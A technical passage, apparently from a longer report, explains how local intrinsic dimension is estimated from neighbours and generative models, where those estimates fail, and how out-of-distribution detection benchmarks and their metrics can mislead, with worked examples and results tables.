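If an input has neighbours at distances 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, the logarithms of 1/0.5, 1/0.7 and 1/0.9 are 0.693, 0.357 and 0.105, which add up to 1.155. Dividing 3 by 1.155 gives an estimated local intrinsic dimension of about 2.6.

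Published versions differ in the numerator. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) give the *k* − 1 version in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* and note that *k* − 2 removes the bias in large samples. Amsaleg and colleagues divide by the full number of distances, which puts *k* in the numerator. For the four distances above, numerators of *k* − 2, *k* − 1 and *k* give estimates of 1.7, 2.6 and 3.5. With 100 neighbours, the choice changes the estimate by about 2%. It doesn't affect a detector that uses one version throughout, because it multiplies every score by the same constant. But a threshold copied from someone else's code may be wrong.

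Random error is the more serious problem when scoring a single input. The k − 2 version has a variance of d²/(k − 3), so its standard error is about 24% of the true dimension with 20 neighbours and 10% with 100. Suppose every normal input has an LID of 10 and every anomaly has an LID of 12. Even with an ideal reference set, a detector using 20 neighbours would have an AUROC of only about 0.7, and one using 100 neighbours would reach about 0.9. Researchers estimating one dimension for a whole dataset can reduce this error by averaging thousands of estimates, preferably with the harmonic mean, but someone judging a single input can't.

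### Two neighbours, principal components and angles

Using many neighbours requires the density to be even, and the manifold flat, over a larger region. The two-nearest-neighbour estimator, TwoNN, uses only the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ of each point's distances to its second and first nearest neighbours. If the density is even out to the second neighbour, the probability that this ratio is below x is 1 − x^(−d) for any x ≥ 1, where *d* is the dimension. TwoNN collects the ratios from many points and fits *d* to their distribution. The estimate from a single ratio, 1/ln μ, is nearly useless because in about one case in ten it is either less than a third of the true dimension or more than 19 times as large. Using TwoNN locally therefore requires pooling the ratios of many points near the input and assuming that the dimension is the same at all of them.

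Local principal component analysis (local PCA) estimates the dimension from directions rather than distances. It computes the covariance matrix of the input's neighbours and counts the large eigenvalues, which correspond to directions in which the neighbours vary substantially. It assumes that the neighbourhood is close to a flat subspace, and *Exploring the Intrinsic Geometry of Diffusion Models with Constrained Inverse Kinematics* (2026) describes it as most reliable on weakly curved, well-sampled manifolds.

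Local PCA also requires a cut-off for which eigenvalues count as large, and the estimate depends heavily on it. A common rule keeps eigenvalues above 5% of the largest. Binnie and colleagues compared eight rules, and the estimates ranged from 5.3 to 11.1 on a curved 6-dimensional manifold in a 36-dimensional space and from 1.0 to 10.5 on a 10-dimensional sphere.

Dimension can also be estimated from the angles between neighbours, as seen from the input. Two random directions in *d* dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/*d*, so these angles tend to be close to right angles when *d* is large. Expected simplex skewness (ESS) uses this by measuring the volumes of the simplices (triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts) that neighbours form. DANCo combines angles with distances and compares both with simulated data of each possible dimension, which makes it slow when there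 are many coordinates.

### Reading dimension from a generative model

Nearest-neighbour methods use only the reference points near the input. A generative model can combine information from the entire dataset, but it has to be trained first. Applying this approach to a network's activations rather than to images would generally require training a generative model of those activations.

Tempczyk, Michaluk and colleagues (2022), in *LIDL*, estimate dimension from the effect of added noise on the density. Imagine three datasets in a plane: one fills a square, one lies on a line segment and one is a single point. If one adds Gaussian noise to each and then doubles the standard deviation of the noise, the density at the centre stays almost the same for the square, halves for the segment and falls to a quarter for the point. In general, noise pushes data off the manifold in D − d directions, where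 *D* is the number of coordinates. For a small noise standard deviation δ, the density ρ at the input therefore satisfies

log ρ(x) = (d − D) log δ + a bounded term

The algorithm follows from this equation:

1. Choose several values of δ.
2. For each value, add noise to the dataset and train a model that can calculate densities. Tempczyk and colleagues use normalising flows, which turn simple random noise into data through an invertible function.
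3. Calculate the log-density of the original input under each model.
4. Plot the log-densities against log δ, fit a straight line and add its slope to *D*.

For an image with 784 pixels and a slope of −770, the estimated LID is 14. The models can be reused for other inputs, but training a separate one for each noise level takes a lot of compute.

FLIPD, which Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, introduced, requires only one diffusion model. Such a model already learns to handle data at many noise levels. Specifically, it learns the score s(x), which is the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data. The Fokker–Planck equation describes how a density changes as noise spreads it out, and it expresses the slope that LIDL fits in terms of the score. When the noise has standard deviation σ and the model does not rescale the data, this gives

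LID(x) ≈ D + σ² [tr(∇s(x)) + ‖s(x)‖²]

where ∇s is the Jacobian of the score and tr is its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries.

For example, suppose the data are spread evenly along the horizontal line y = 0 in a plane. With noise, the log-density falls away from the line as −y²/(2σ²), so the score is (0, −y/σ²). On the line, the score is zero and its Jacobian has a trace of −1/σ². The formula gives 2 − 1 = 1, the dimension of the line. For real images, the trace can be approximated using random vectors, much like the Frobenius norm. This makes FLIPD fast enough for Stable Diffusion.

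*A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Yeats, Jacobson and colleagues, 2025) gives an even simpler method, which adds noise to the input and has the diffusion model predict it. The model can predict the part of the noise that pushed the input off the manifold, because normal data don't lie there, but not the part along the manifold, because a shift along it produces what looks like another ordinary example. Each direction along the manifold contributes about 1 to the squared error and every other direction about 0, so the total squared error is approximately the LID. The method needs no derivatives, and the paper used only eight noise samples per input.

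Other methods count singular values. The normal bundle estimator adds noise to the input many times, collects the resulting scores in a matrix and counts its non-negligible singular values. At low noise the scores point straight back towards the manifold, so this count is *D* − *d*. Its inventors propose 4*D* noisy copies (16,384 for an activation with 4,096 coordinates) and recommend always using more than *D*. *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (2026) uses the ratios of singular values, rather than their differences, to decide where to stop counting.

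With a generator that turns a few latent variables into an image, one can instead count the non-negligible singular values of the generator's Jacobian. Each corresponds to a direction in which the generator can vary the image. This count has to be adapted for normalising flows, because they are invertible and their Jacobians have no singular values of zero. ID-NF trains flows at different noise levels and compares their singular values. Those for directions off the manifold shrink as the noise decreases, while those for directions along it stay roughly constant.

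Tempczyk, Garncarek and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Wiener Process Perspective on Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation Methods* that a drawback of ID-NF is that data far from an input can affect the singular values it uses there, whereas LIDL and FLIPD in theory depend only on the data near the input. Suppose a flow has learned 10,000 numbers from a Gaussian centred on 0, and another 10,000 from a Gaussian centred on 100 are added. The data near 0 are unchanged, but the flow has to stretch space differently to produce both groups, so its singular values near 0 can change.

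### When LID equals the rank of a Jacobian

If a smooth function *G* maps latent variables *z* to data, the LID at x = G(z) equals the rank of *G*'s Jacobian at *z* under three conditions: the latent variables vary in every direction around *z*, the rank is constant near *z*, and no other part of the latent space produces data near *x*. A special case is a map from *d* coordinates to a *d*-dimensional manifold. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025) note in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* that the Jacobian of such a map has rank *d*.

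The function G(z) = z³ violates the constant-rank condition. Its derivative is zero at z = 0, so the Jacobian has rank 0 there, although the outputs fill a line, which is a manifold of dimension 1. If z is Gaussian, the probability that the output lies within r of zero grows as r^(1/3), so Houle's LID there is 1/3.

The network under examination processes data rather than generating them, so its Jacobian is a different matrix. Let *J* be its Jacobian from input to activation, and let the columns of *T* be the *d* directions in which real data vary around the input. The LID of the activations is the rank of *JT*, again provided that this rank is constant nearby and that no distant inputs produce activations in the same place. The rank of *JT* is at most *d* and at most the rank of *J*, but it needn't equal either.

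For instance, suppose inputs have three coordinates but real data vary only in the first. If the network copies its input, *J* has rank 3 but the activations have an LID of 1. If the network instead deletes the first coordinate and keeps the other two, *J* has rank 2 but the activations don't vary, so their LID is 0. Unlike LID, a Jacobian spectrum therefore includes sensitivity to changes that never occur in real data.

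With real networks, one also has to decide which singular values to treat as zero. The effective rank cannot replace this decision, because diag(3, 0.1) has rank 2 but an effective rank of only about 1. Whether an estimator detects the weaker direction depends on its scale and on the noise.

### How accurate the estimators are

Synthetic manifolds have a known dimension, so researchers can measure errors directly. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) compares ten estimators on 24 of them. These are average estimates from up to 20 datasets per manifold:

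| Manifold | True dimension | MLE | TwoNN | ESS | Local PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius band | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Sphere | 10 | 9.0 | 9.4 | 10.2 | 11.0 |
| Gaussian | 20 | 15.5 | 17.0 | 19.8 | 20.0 |
| Cube | 24 | 17.2 | 18.8 | 24.4 | 25.0 |
| Cube | 70 | 35.7 | 40.2 | 70.0 | 71.0 |

The distance-based estimators, MLE and TwoNN, are accurate in two dimensions but find only about half of the dimensions when there are 70. ESS does much better in high dimensions. Local PCA appears accurate only because its estimate in all five rows equals the number of coordinates in the surrounding space, which on these manifolds is at most one more than the true dimension. It would give a poor estimate for a 20-dimensional manifold among the 4,096 coordinates of an activation.

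Yeats and colleagues tested the model-based methods on manifolds with many more coordinates than dimensions. They used 2,000 points from each manifold and trained a small transformer as the diffusion model. The table shows the average absolute error, with 50 neighbours for MLE and ESS and a noise level of 0.05 for the other two:

| Manifold | True dimension | MLE | ESS | Denoising error | FLIPD |
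|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 16 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Twin peaks | 128 | 79.0 | 7.1 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Clifford torus | 32 | 3.5 | 29.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Nonlinear | 32 | 11.7 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 12.9 |

The denoising method has the best average, and each of the other methods fails badly on at least one manifold. The estimates also depend on the type of network. When Yeats and colleagues replaced the transformer with a simpler fully connected network, the error on the torus rose to about 29 for the denoising method and 31 for FLIPD. Kamkari and colleagues found that FLIPD's estimates for natural images varied with the architecture, although the estimates remained useful for ranking images by complexity.

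Estimators that do well on synthetic data can fail on real data. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux tested eight estimators on 18 synthetic manifolds, and one of the best was CA-PCA, a version of local PCA that corrects for curvature. On 6,742 images of the handwritten digit 1, which researchers generally believe to have a dimension between 8 and 11, MLE gave 9.0 and TwoNN gave 13.0, but CA-PCA gave 84.7. On photographs of a sculpted face that varied only in camera position and lighting, with three degrees of freedom, TwoNN gave 3.5 and CA-PCA gave 25.7. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux think many small eigenvalues added up in these high-dimensional spaces and inflated CA-PCA's estimates. They still recommend it as one of two default choices, but that seems unwise for activations, which often have thousands of coordinates too.

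The choice of settings can also make an estimator look better than it is. Binnie and colleagues found that tuning the settings to each benchmark manifold often gave good results, but that the same settings then failed elsewhere. This kind of tuning is impossible on real data because the true dimension is unknown.

### Where the estimates go wrong

In high dimensions, even the nearest neighbours are far away. Suppose 10,000 reference points fill a ball of radius 1 evenly, with an input at the centre. In 5 dimensions, the input's 20th neighbour is typically about 0.29 away. In 50 dimensions, it is about 0.88 away, so the "local" neighbourhood reaches most of the way to the ball's surface. Reducing that distance to 0.29 would take roughly 2 × 10²⁸ points. Local PCA is also limited because *k* neighbours can reveal at most *k* directions, so an estimate close to *k* is suspect. Using angles or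 a generative model can help, as the results for ESS and FLIPD on the 128-dimensional manifold show, but neither is reliable on every shape.

Curvature makes a flat approximation worse and can raise or lower the estimate. With 500 points on a twisted 3-dimensional surface, Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux got 3.4 from MLE and 5.8 from local PCA, which counted the bending as extra dimensions. Binnie and colleagues compared two 6-dimensional manifolds, an ordinary sphere and the set of rotations in four dimensions. As *k* grew, the MLE settled below 6 on the sphere and above 6 on the rotations. A correction factor that raises all estimates to offset the usual underestimation would therefore make some of them worse.

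Noise adds dimensions to the data, so the correct local intrinsic dimension depends on the scale. In *LIDL*, Tempczyk and colleagues give the example of a particle that moves along a curve in a plane. An instrument records the particle's position with some error and rounds it to a grid. At the scale of the rounding, the data are isolated points with dimension 0. At the scale of the measurement error, they form a 2-dimensional cloud, and at larger scales they form a 1-dimensional curve.

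Even slight noise in the data can inflate the estimated dimension when there are many coordinates. Yeats and colleagues prove that the denoising error is on average at least d + (D − d) · τ²/(σ² + τ²), where τ is the thickness of the data around the manifold and σ is the added noise. For activations with 4,096 coordinates and a true dimension of 20, a thickness of only a tenth of the added noise raises this lower bound from 20 to about 60. More data doesn't correct this. A larger neighbourhood or more added noise can, but either makes the estimate more vulnerable to curvature.

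Real directions of variation can also be small enough to resemble noise. In photographs of faces, turning the head changes far more pixels than moving the eyes, so an estimator that works at the scale of head movements may miss eye movements. *HomID* (2025) is a benchmark for this difference in scale between directions, which it describes as a previously underexplored cause of failure.

An estimate at a coarse scale can also mix points from separate manifolds. In the 2025 paper, Tempczyk and colleagues calculate LIDL's estimate for data on two parallel lines. Every point has a true LID of 1, but when the noise is about 0.6 times the gap between the lines, the estimate rises to nearly 1.6. Activations from different kinds of prompts might cause the same problem if they lie on separate but nearby manifolds.

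Uneven density matters particularly for anomaly detection because it can make rare inputs appear to have a higher dimension. Tempczyk and colleagues derive a formula for Gaussian data that can be used to calculate this effect. For a 100-dimensional Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and added noise with a variance of 0.1, LIDL's estimate is 91 at the mean, about 99 at a typical distance from it, and 124 at twice that distance. The true dimension is 100 everywhere, so the estimate partly measures distance from the mean, which the Mahalanobis distance measures more directly.

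Neighbour-based estimates behave similarly when an input is far from all the reference data. Suppose the four nearest neighbours are at distances 9.0, 9.2, 9.4 and 9.5. The MLE is then about 31, even if the input and every reference point lie in a plane. The estimate is high because the distances are nearly equal. It may be a useful outlier score, but calling it a dimension is misleading.

Boundaries in the data usually lower the estimate, because an input near an edge has neighbours on only one side. For data spread evenly along an interval, LIDL's estimate falls from 1 to about 0.7 close to either end. The effect is worse in high dimensions, where most points are near a boundary. In a 20-dimensional ball, for example, 88% of the volume is in the outermost tenth of the radius. Inputs near the edge of the reference data may be normal, so a detector that flags low values could raise many false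 alarms there.

Small batches create a different problem. To save time, researchers often look for an input's neighbours only within the batch the network is currently processing. Houle, Oria and Xu (2026) argue in *Efficient Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation in Evolving Deep Representations* that this usually measures the global structure of the data. Their illustration uses 8 neighbours from a batch of 20, which is 42% of the other examples. Using 8 neighbours from a training set of 300 would cover less than 3%.

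The proposed remedy, the Nearest Distance Cache, stores the shortest distances from each example to others in earlier batches. With a memory of ten batches, 8 neighbours would be about 4% of the distances considered, instead of 42% with a single batch. Because the network changes during training, the method is also designed to detect and discard outdated distances. In tests on a small network with synthetic data and on an image classifier, the cache came closer than single batches to the estimates from the full training set. A detector for a finished model doesn't need the cache, because the activations no longer change and one can store a large reference set once and search all of it.

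### Do token embeddings form a manifold?

The manifold assumption is in doubt for language models. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested whether a model's token embeddings look like a sample from a manifold. For each token, they counted how many other embeddings lay within each radius of its embedding and plotted the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the radius. On a smooth manifold, the plot should be close to a straight line whose slope is the dimension. Around the token "#" in GPT-2, for example, the slope is about 53.

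The test rejects the hypothesis of a manifold around a token if the slope changes significantly as the radius grows. Robinson and colleagues also tested for a looser structure, a fibre bundle, in which data have additional small-scale variation around a lower-dimensional surface. In a fibre bundle, the slope may decrease at larger radii but should never increase.

"Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis" reports tokens that violate the hypothesis in all four models it examined (GPT-2, Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B). All except Pythia also had tokens that violated the fibre bundle hypothesis. In GPT-2 the irregular tokens can appear only at the beginning of words, and in Pythia nearly all are fragments with little meaning on their own. Llemma and Mistral have the same vocabulary, but their irregular tokens follow different patterns, which seem to depend on training as well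 as on the tokens.

A rejection can mean that there is no manifold around the token or that the manifold has very high curvature. Failing to reject doesn't show that there is a manifold. The test also examines only embeddings, before the model combines them with context. Robinson and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, irregularities in the embeddings persist in the output of generic transformers, and they estimate that Mistral and Pythia meet those conditions. This is still weaker evidence than testing the activations at a middle layer, where a detector would probably measure LID.

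Houle's definition still applies despite these results because it requires only a growth rate, but they make it doubtful that LID can be interpreted as the number of independent ways a prompt could vary. The distribution of local dimensions around GPT-2's tokens also has at least three distinct peaks, so a score from an early layer may mainly reflect which token the model is processing. It is safer to compare activations at the same layer and at similar positions, such as the last token of a question.

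### Choosing the settings and testing them

The reference set probably matters most. It should come from the trusted set and cover the kinds of input that the detector will encounter. Its size should stay fixed, because adding points brings the nearest neighbours closer and changes the scale. When scoring a trusted example, the reference set must exclude that example and any exact duplicates, since a distance of zero makes the logarithm in the MLE infinite. For model-based estimators, the threshold should come from trusted examples that the generative model did not train on. Otherwise new inputs may look unusual merely because they are new to the generative model.

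Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux suggest choosing the number of neighbours, *k*, by trying a range of values and finding a stretch where the estimates barely change. Their algorithm picks the three consecutive values of *k* whose estimates have the smallest standard deviation. If no stretch is clearly more stable than the others, it averages over the whole range. In their test with 1,000 points on a 5-dimensional sphere, most neighbour-based estimators settled between 20 and 50 neighbours. A detector should choose *k* once, on trusted data, and use it for every input. Otherwise two inputs could get different scores only because the algorithm chose different values of *k*.

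The noise level has to be chosen by a similar search. *Minimax Rate for Diffusion-Guided Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation based on Fokker-Planck Equation* (2026) describes these estimates as scale-dependent approximations and notes that errors in the learned score may make them less accurate. The added noise should be larger than any rounding or measurement error but smaller than the gaps between separate groups of data. Pixel values in an ordinary digital image, scaled between 0 and 1, are about 0.004 apart, so an estimate made with noise far below that would only reflect this spacing. No single level works everywhere. When Yeats and colleagues raised the noise from 0.01 to 0.05, the error of the denoising method fell from 17.5 to 4.2 on the torus but rose from 0.5 to 4.5 on the 128-dimensional manifold.

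One can test stability by splitting the reference set in half, estimating the LID of the same inputs with each half, and checking whether both halves rank the inputs similarly. It also helps to repeat the test with half and twice as many neighbours, or with different noise levels and random seeds. For a detector, the ranking matters more than the absolute values, because multiplying every estimate by the same positive constant leaves the AUROC unchanged. If the ranking changes substantially, the detector's scores depend on the settings as well as the inputs.

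A stable estimate can still be wrong, as the example of the sphere and the rotations shows. A useful check is to run the estimator on synthetic data of known dimension, with as many points as the reference set and as many coordinates as the real data. If the estimator gives 15 for a 20-dimensional Gaussian, an estimate of 15 for real activations is no reason to believe that they vary in only 15 directions.

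## Choosing test sets and reading detection scores

One can test an anomaly score by feeding the network inputs from another source and checking whether they score higher than normal inputs. Most standard benchmarks for this use images. The results depend heavily on the choice of outside images and the error metric.

### How an OOD benchmark works

An image benchmark starts with a normal dataset, often ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The builder takes a classifier trained on those photographs, holds out some normal images, and chooses foreign datasets whose classes are not among the 1,000. The detector scores the held-out normal images and the foreign ones, and the AUROC measures how well the scores separate the two groups.

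Near-OOD images resemble the normal data, unlike far-OOD images. If the normal data is CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures of animals and vehicles, then pictures of bottles and apples are near-OOD, while handwritten digits and textures are far-OOD.

Standard benchmarks test only for new content (semantic shift). "Full-spectrum" benchmarks also vary the style of images from the normal classes (covariate shift), such as by adding blurred photos and drawings. These images are still labeled normal, so if dogs are a normal class, flagging a blurry photo of a dog counts as a false positive.

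### OpenOOD and three simple baselines

The most widely used collection is *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which put over 30 detection methods into one codebase. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) expanded the ImageNet tests and raised the number of methods to 40. It also separated the classes of foreign images used for training, tuning and testing, because some classes available for training in the first version appeared again in the test.

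Any new geometric detector for images should at least beat three baselines. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability that the classifier gives its top label, and a low value counts as anomalous. The Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean usually uses activations from the layer before the logits. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from an activation to its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the training activations. Zhang and colleagues report these AUROCs:

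| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K. None of the 40 methods is best on every benchmark. Nearest neighbours, for example, score highest on CIFAR-10, but on the near-OOD sets for ImageNet-1K they score lower than MSP, which needs no reference data. Most methods' scores drop by more than 0.10 in the full-spectrum version of that near-OOD test.

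The gap between near and far scores on ImageNet is not very informative, because the near sets are harder by construction. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that it is hard to say which foreign classes are similar to them, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the foreign datasets by how difficult they were for detectors.

### The false-positive rate at 95% detection

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working detector uses only one. Consider two detectors that both have an AUROC of 0.9:

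- Detector A scores 90% of anomalies above every normal input and the other 10% below every normal input.
- Detector B scores every anomaly above 90% of normal inputs and below the remaining 10%.

Detector A can catch most anomalies with no false alarms, while Detector B catches none until it has flagged a tenth of normal inputs.

Researchers therefore often also report the false-positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR@95. They set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of anomalies, then measure the share of normal inputs it flags. The rate is 100% for detector A, which has to flag every normal input before it catches the last of those anomalies, and 10% for detector B.

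Many papers use the same name for a different quantity. They set the threshold so that 95% of normal inputs pass, then report the miss rate, which is the share of anomalies that also pass. Detector A's miss rate is 10% and detector B's is 100%, so the ranking reverses. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (2025) also found a large gap between the two versions on real images. OpenOOD treats anomalies as the class to detect, but the results in the rest of this section that use a 95% threshold are miss rates.

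In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested 44 ImageNet classifiers on OpenOOD's five foreign datasets. The average miss rate was 52.7% for MSP, 48.9% for nearest neighbours and 42.5% for the Mahalanobis distance, which came last in OpenOOD's own table. The choice of network probably explains much of this difference in ranking. OpenOOD used a ResNet-50 (a common image classifier) with an accuracy of 76%. Müller and Hein's ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 81%, and on it the Mahalanobis distance had a miss rate of 49.5%, compared with 72.0% for MSP. A comparison on a single network is therefore weak evidence that one score is better than another.

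They also found that dividing each activation by its length before computing the Mahalanobis distance cut the average miss rate from 42.5% to 34.9%. In many networks, activation length varies a lot between images, and short activations get a low distance whatever the image shows, so even plain black images can pass as normal.

*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, October 2026) improved on this for 16 of 17 networks. Its score compares the distance to the nearest class mean with the variance of the distances to all class means. The score needs no tuning or foreign images, which makes it a good baseline for new detectors.

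### When anomalies are rare

Suppose a detector receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 1,000 are anomalies, and catches 95% of the anomalies with a false-positive rate of 5%. It raises 950 true alarms and 49,950 false ones (5% of the 999,000 normal inputs), so under 2% of its alarms are real.

This detector is excellent by benchmark standards. Its AUROC is 0.99 if the scores of normal inputs and anomalies follow bell curves of equal width. The problem doesn't show up in benchmarks because such a large share of their test images are foreign. OpenOOD tests ImageNet-1K detectors with 45,000 normal images and, in one of its near-OOD sets, 49,000 foreign ones. With that mixture, about 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

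For half of the alarms in the example to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. That requires an AUROC of 0.9996 under the same bell-curve assumption. Measuring such a low rate takes a lot of normal data. A test with 1,000 normal inputs would produce only about one false alarm. A test with 100,000 would produce about 100, which gives a standard error of roughly a tenth of the rate.

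*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes the area under the precision–recall curve as particularly informative when OOD inputs are rare. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, so it depends on how common anomalies are. The test set therefore needs a realistic proportion of anomalies, or the researcher has to recalculate precision for the expected proportion. Reporting the share of anomalies caught at a false-positive rate the operator can accept is probably more useful.

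### Benchmarks for language models

OpenOOD v1.5 concentrates on image classification, though Zhang and colleagues planned a second version that would include language tasks. For text classifiers one can build the same kind of test. *OpenAutoNLU* (2026), which presents software for training such classifiers, uses four grades of foreign text:

1. Close: classes left out of training, from the same broad category as the normal ones.
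2. Mid: left-out classes from other categories in the same dataset.
3. Far: text from a different dataset, such as general requests to a digital assistant when the normal data are banking queries.
4. Very far: computer-generated gibberish.

A detector that catches only gibberish has probably noticed little more than broken text, so it is worth reporting each grade separately.

Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model, on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its accuracy on normal data was 96%, but detectors based on its uncertainty missed more than 95% of examples from SNLI and more than 92% from QNLI, two foreign datasets. The SNLI misses are less serious because SNLI has the same task and the same three labels as the normal data. Accepting QNLI examples as normal is a clearer failure because the task there is to judge whether a sentence answers a question.

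General-purpose language models are harder to test because they have no fixed list of classes and their training data covers almost every kind of text. Fine-tuning a model on one task makes it clearer what counts as normal. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on normal data can also improve detection, based on experiments with LLaMA models.

Newer benchmarks cover models that take both images and text. *OODBench* (2026) tests models including GPT-4o and Gemini on familiar classes in unfamiliar images. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) introduces a concept-recognition benchmark. Both seem to test mainly what a model recognises, not whether a separate detector flags the change.

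### Foreign images that are not foreign

Some of the image benchmarks contain serious errors. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023, *In or Out?*) inspected 400 random images from each of 12 foreign datasets that researchers use with ImageNet-1K. Of the Places images, 59.5% showed an object from one of the 1,000 normal classes. The share was 57.0% in Species, 41.6% in SSB-hard and 25.6% in Textures, but only 4.9% in OpenImage-O and 2.5% in iNaturalist.

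Sometimes the classes overlap, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases, a foreign image has an object from a normal class in the background. One such image shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, in front of oranges, which are. A strong classifier confidently labelled the oranges, and the benchmark counted this as a failure to detect a foreign image. A weaker classifier guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which the benchmark counted as a successful detection.

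This limits the AUROC a detector can reach. If 41.6% of the images in SSB-hard are really normal, a perfect detector would score them like any other normal image, and its AUROC would be 0.584 + 0.416 × 0.5 ≈ 0.79. To flag 95% of SSB-hard, the detector would also have to flag 88% of all normal images. OpenOOD v1.5 still includes SSB-hard and Textures. Its near-OOD score for ImageNet-1K is an average over SSB-hard and one clean dataset. If its copy of SSB-hard is equally contaminated, the maximum score is about 0.90, and MSP's 0.76 should be compared with that.

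The clean dataset is NINCO, which Bitterwolf and colleagues built by checking every image themselves. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a similar error in another benchmark, whose foreign set included a class from the training data. Correcting the error raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

The set of normal images can contain errors too. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) identifies 655 images in ImageNet-1K's 50,000-image validation set that belong to none of the 1,000 classes. A perfect detector would flag all of them and appear to have a false-positive rate of 1.3%. Verifying a rate of 0.1% on this set requires removing such images first.

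Rozumnyi and colleagues then used the 655 images as a foreign test set. For every classifier trained on ImageNet-1K labels, even the best of 21 detection methods missed at least 64.4% of them. No combination of model and method that they tried had a miss rate below 51%, including those using models that match images with text. For one strong classifier, the lowest miss rate was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO. The foreign images came from the same collection process as the normal ones, so a detector can't rely on differences in collection.

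### Detecting the style or the dataset

Differences in style seem to account for some of the progress on older benchmarks. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) keeps the style similar by selecting 31,807 images of 637 new classes from the larger collection that ImageNet-1K comes from. It compares MSP with eight other methods on 13 networks. The best method beat MSP by 0.055 AUROC on OpenImage-O, which has a different origin, but no method beat it by as much as 0.01 on ImageNet-OOD. MSP's AUROC there was 0.80, compared with 0.65 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.59 for nearest neighbours.

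Next they treated sketches of the normal classes as normal inputs and ImageNet-OOD photographs as anomalous ones. The AUROC fell to 0.46 for MSP, 0.31 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.26 for nearest neighbours. The two distance scores usually rated a drawing of a familiar object as more anomalous than a photograph of an unfamiliar one.

If a researcher trains part of the detector on foreign images, it may also learn to recognise a particular dataset. Holding out some images from that dataset doesn't reveal this, because they share its peculiarities. Lee and Kang held out entire datasets instead. They fitted a linear classifier to activations and got these average AUROCs, shown next to their untrained score:

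| Normal data | Trained on the same foreign dataset | Trained only on other foreign datasets | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.891 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.945 | 0.747 | 0.808 |

On CIFAR-100, training on foreign images made the detector worse on a new foreign dataset, while choosing a single constant on OpenOOD's validation images caused no such problem. A detector that feeds singular values or LID estimates into a trained classifier should therefore be tested on at least one type of anomaly that was absent from its training.

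### Are the detectors answering the right question?

Li and colleagues argue that these detectors would remain unreliable even with perfect test sets, because training a classifier doesn't require it to learn what separates its own classes from everything else. To measure how much of this information its activations contain, they trained a linear classifier on activations from both normal and foreign inputs. Even with the largest network they tried, the linear classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95, and they consider the remaining error irreducible.

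A larger part of the error came from directions in the activations that were irrelevant to the task. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions raised its AUROC by over 0.10 on average. But finding those directions required foreign examples, and the directions that worked best for one foreign dataset made detection worse on others.

They also reject several common remedies. Training the classifier to be uncertain on foreign images reduced its accuracy by over 10% on altered images of normal classes. Adding an "other" class worked only for anomalies similar to that class's training examples. For example, a small network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", correctly rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters.

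Modelling the density of the normal data doesn't fully solve the problem either. In one example, normal data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and anomalies follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An exact model of the normal density gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far below 0 gives 0.92, because it scores larger numbers as more anomalous and these anomalies tend to be larger than the normal data.

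Published responses mostly qualify the argument. *Decodable but Not Detectable* calls its findings complementary and notes that the benchmark error it found could be removed. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites theorems showing that no method can learn to detect OOD inputs in general without assumptions about the data.

Other results suggest that the gap can be narrowed. Müller and Hein's normalisation removed a substantial share of the errors without any foreign data. Lee and Kang's linear classifier beat their untrained score on unseen foreign datasets for ImageNet, so some useful directions transfer, although the CIFAR-100 result suggests otherwise. Li and colleagues seem right that no score of this kind can guarantee detection of arbitrary foreign inputs, but this matters less to someone who can specify the important anomalies and test for them.

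### What a benchmark can show about the model's process

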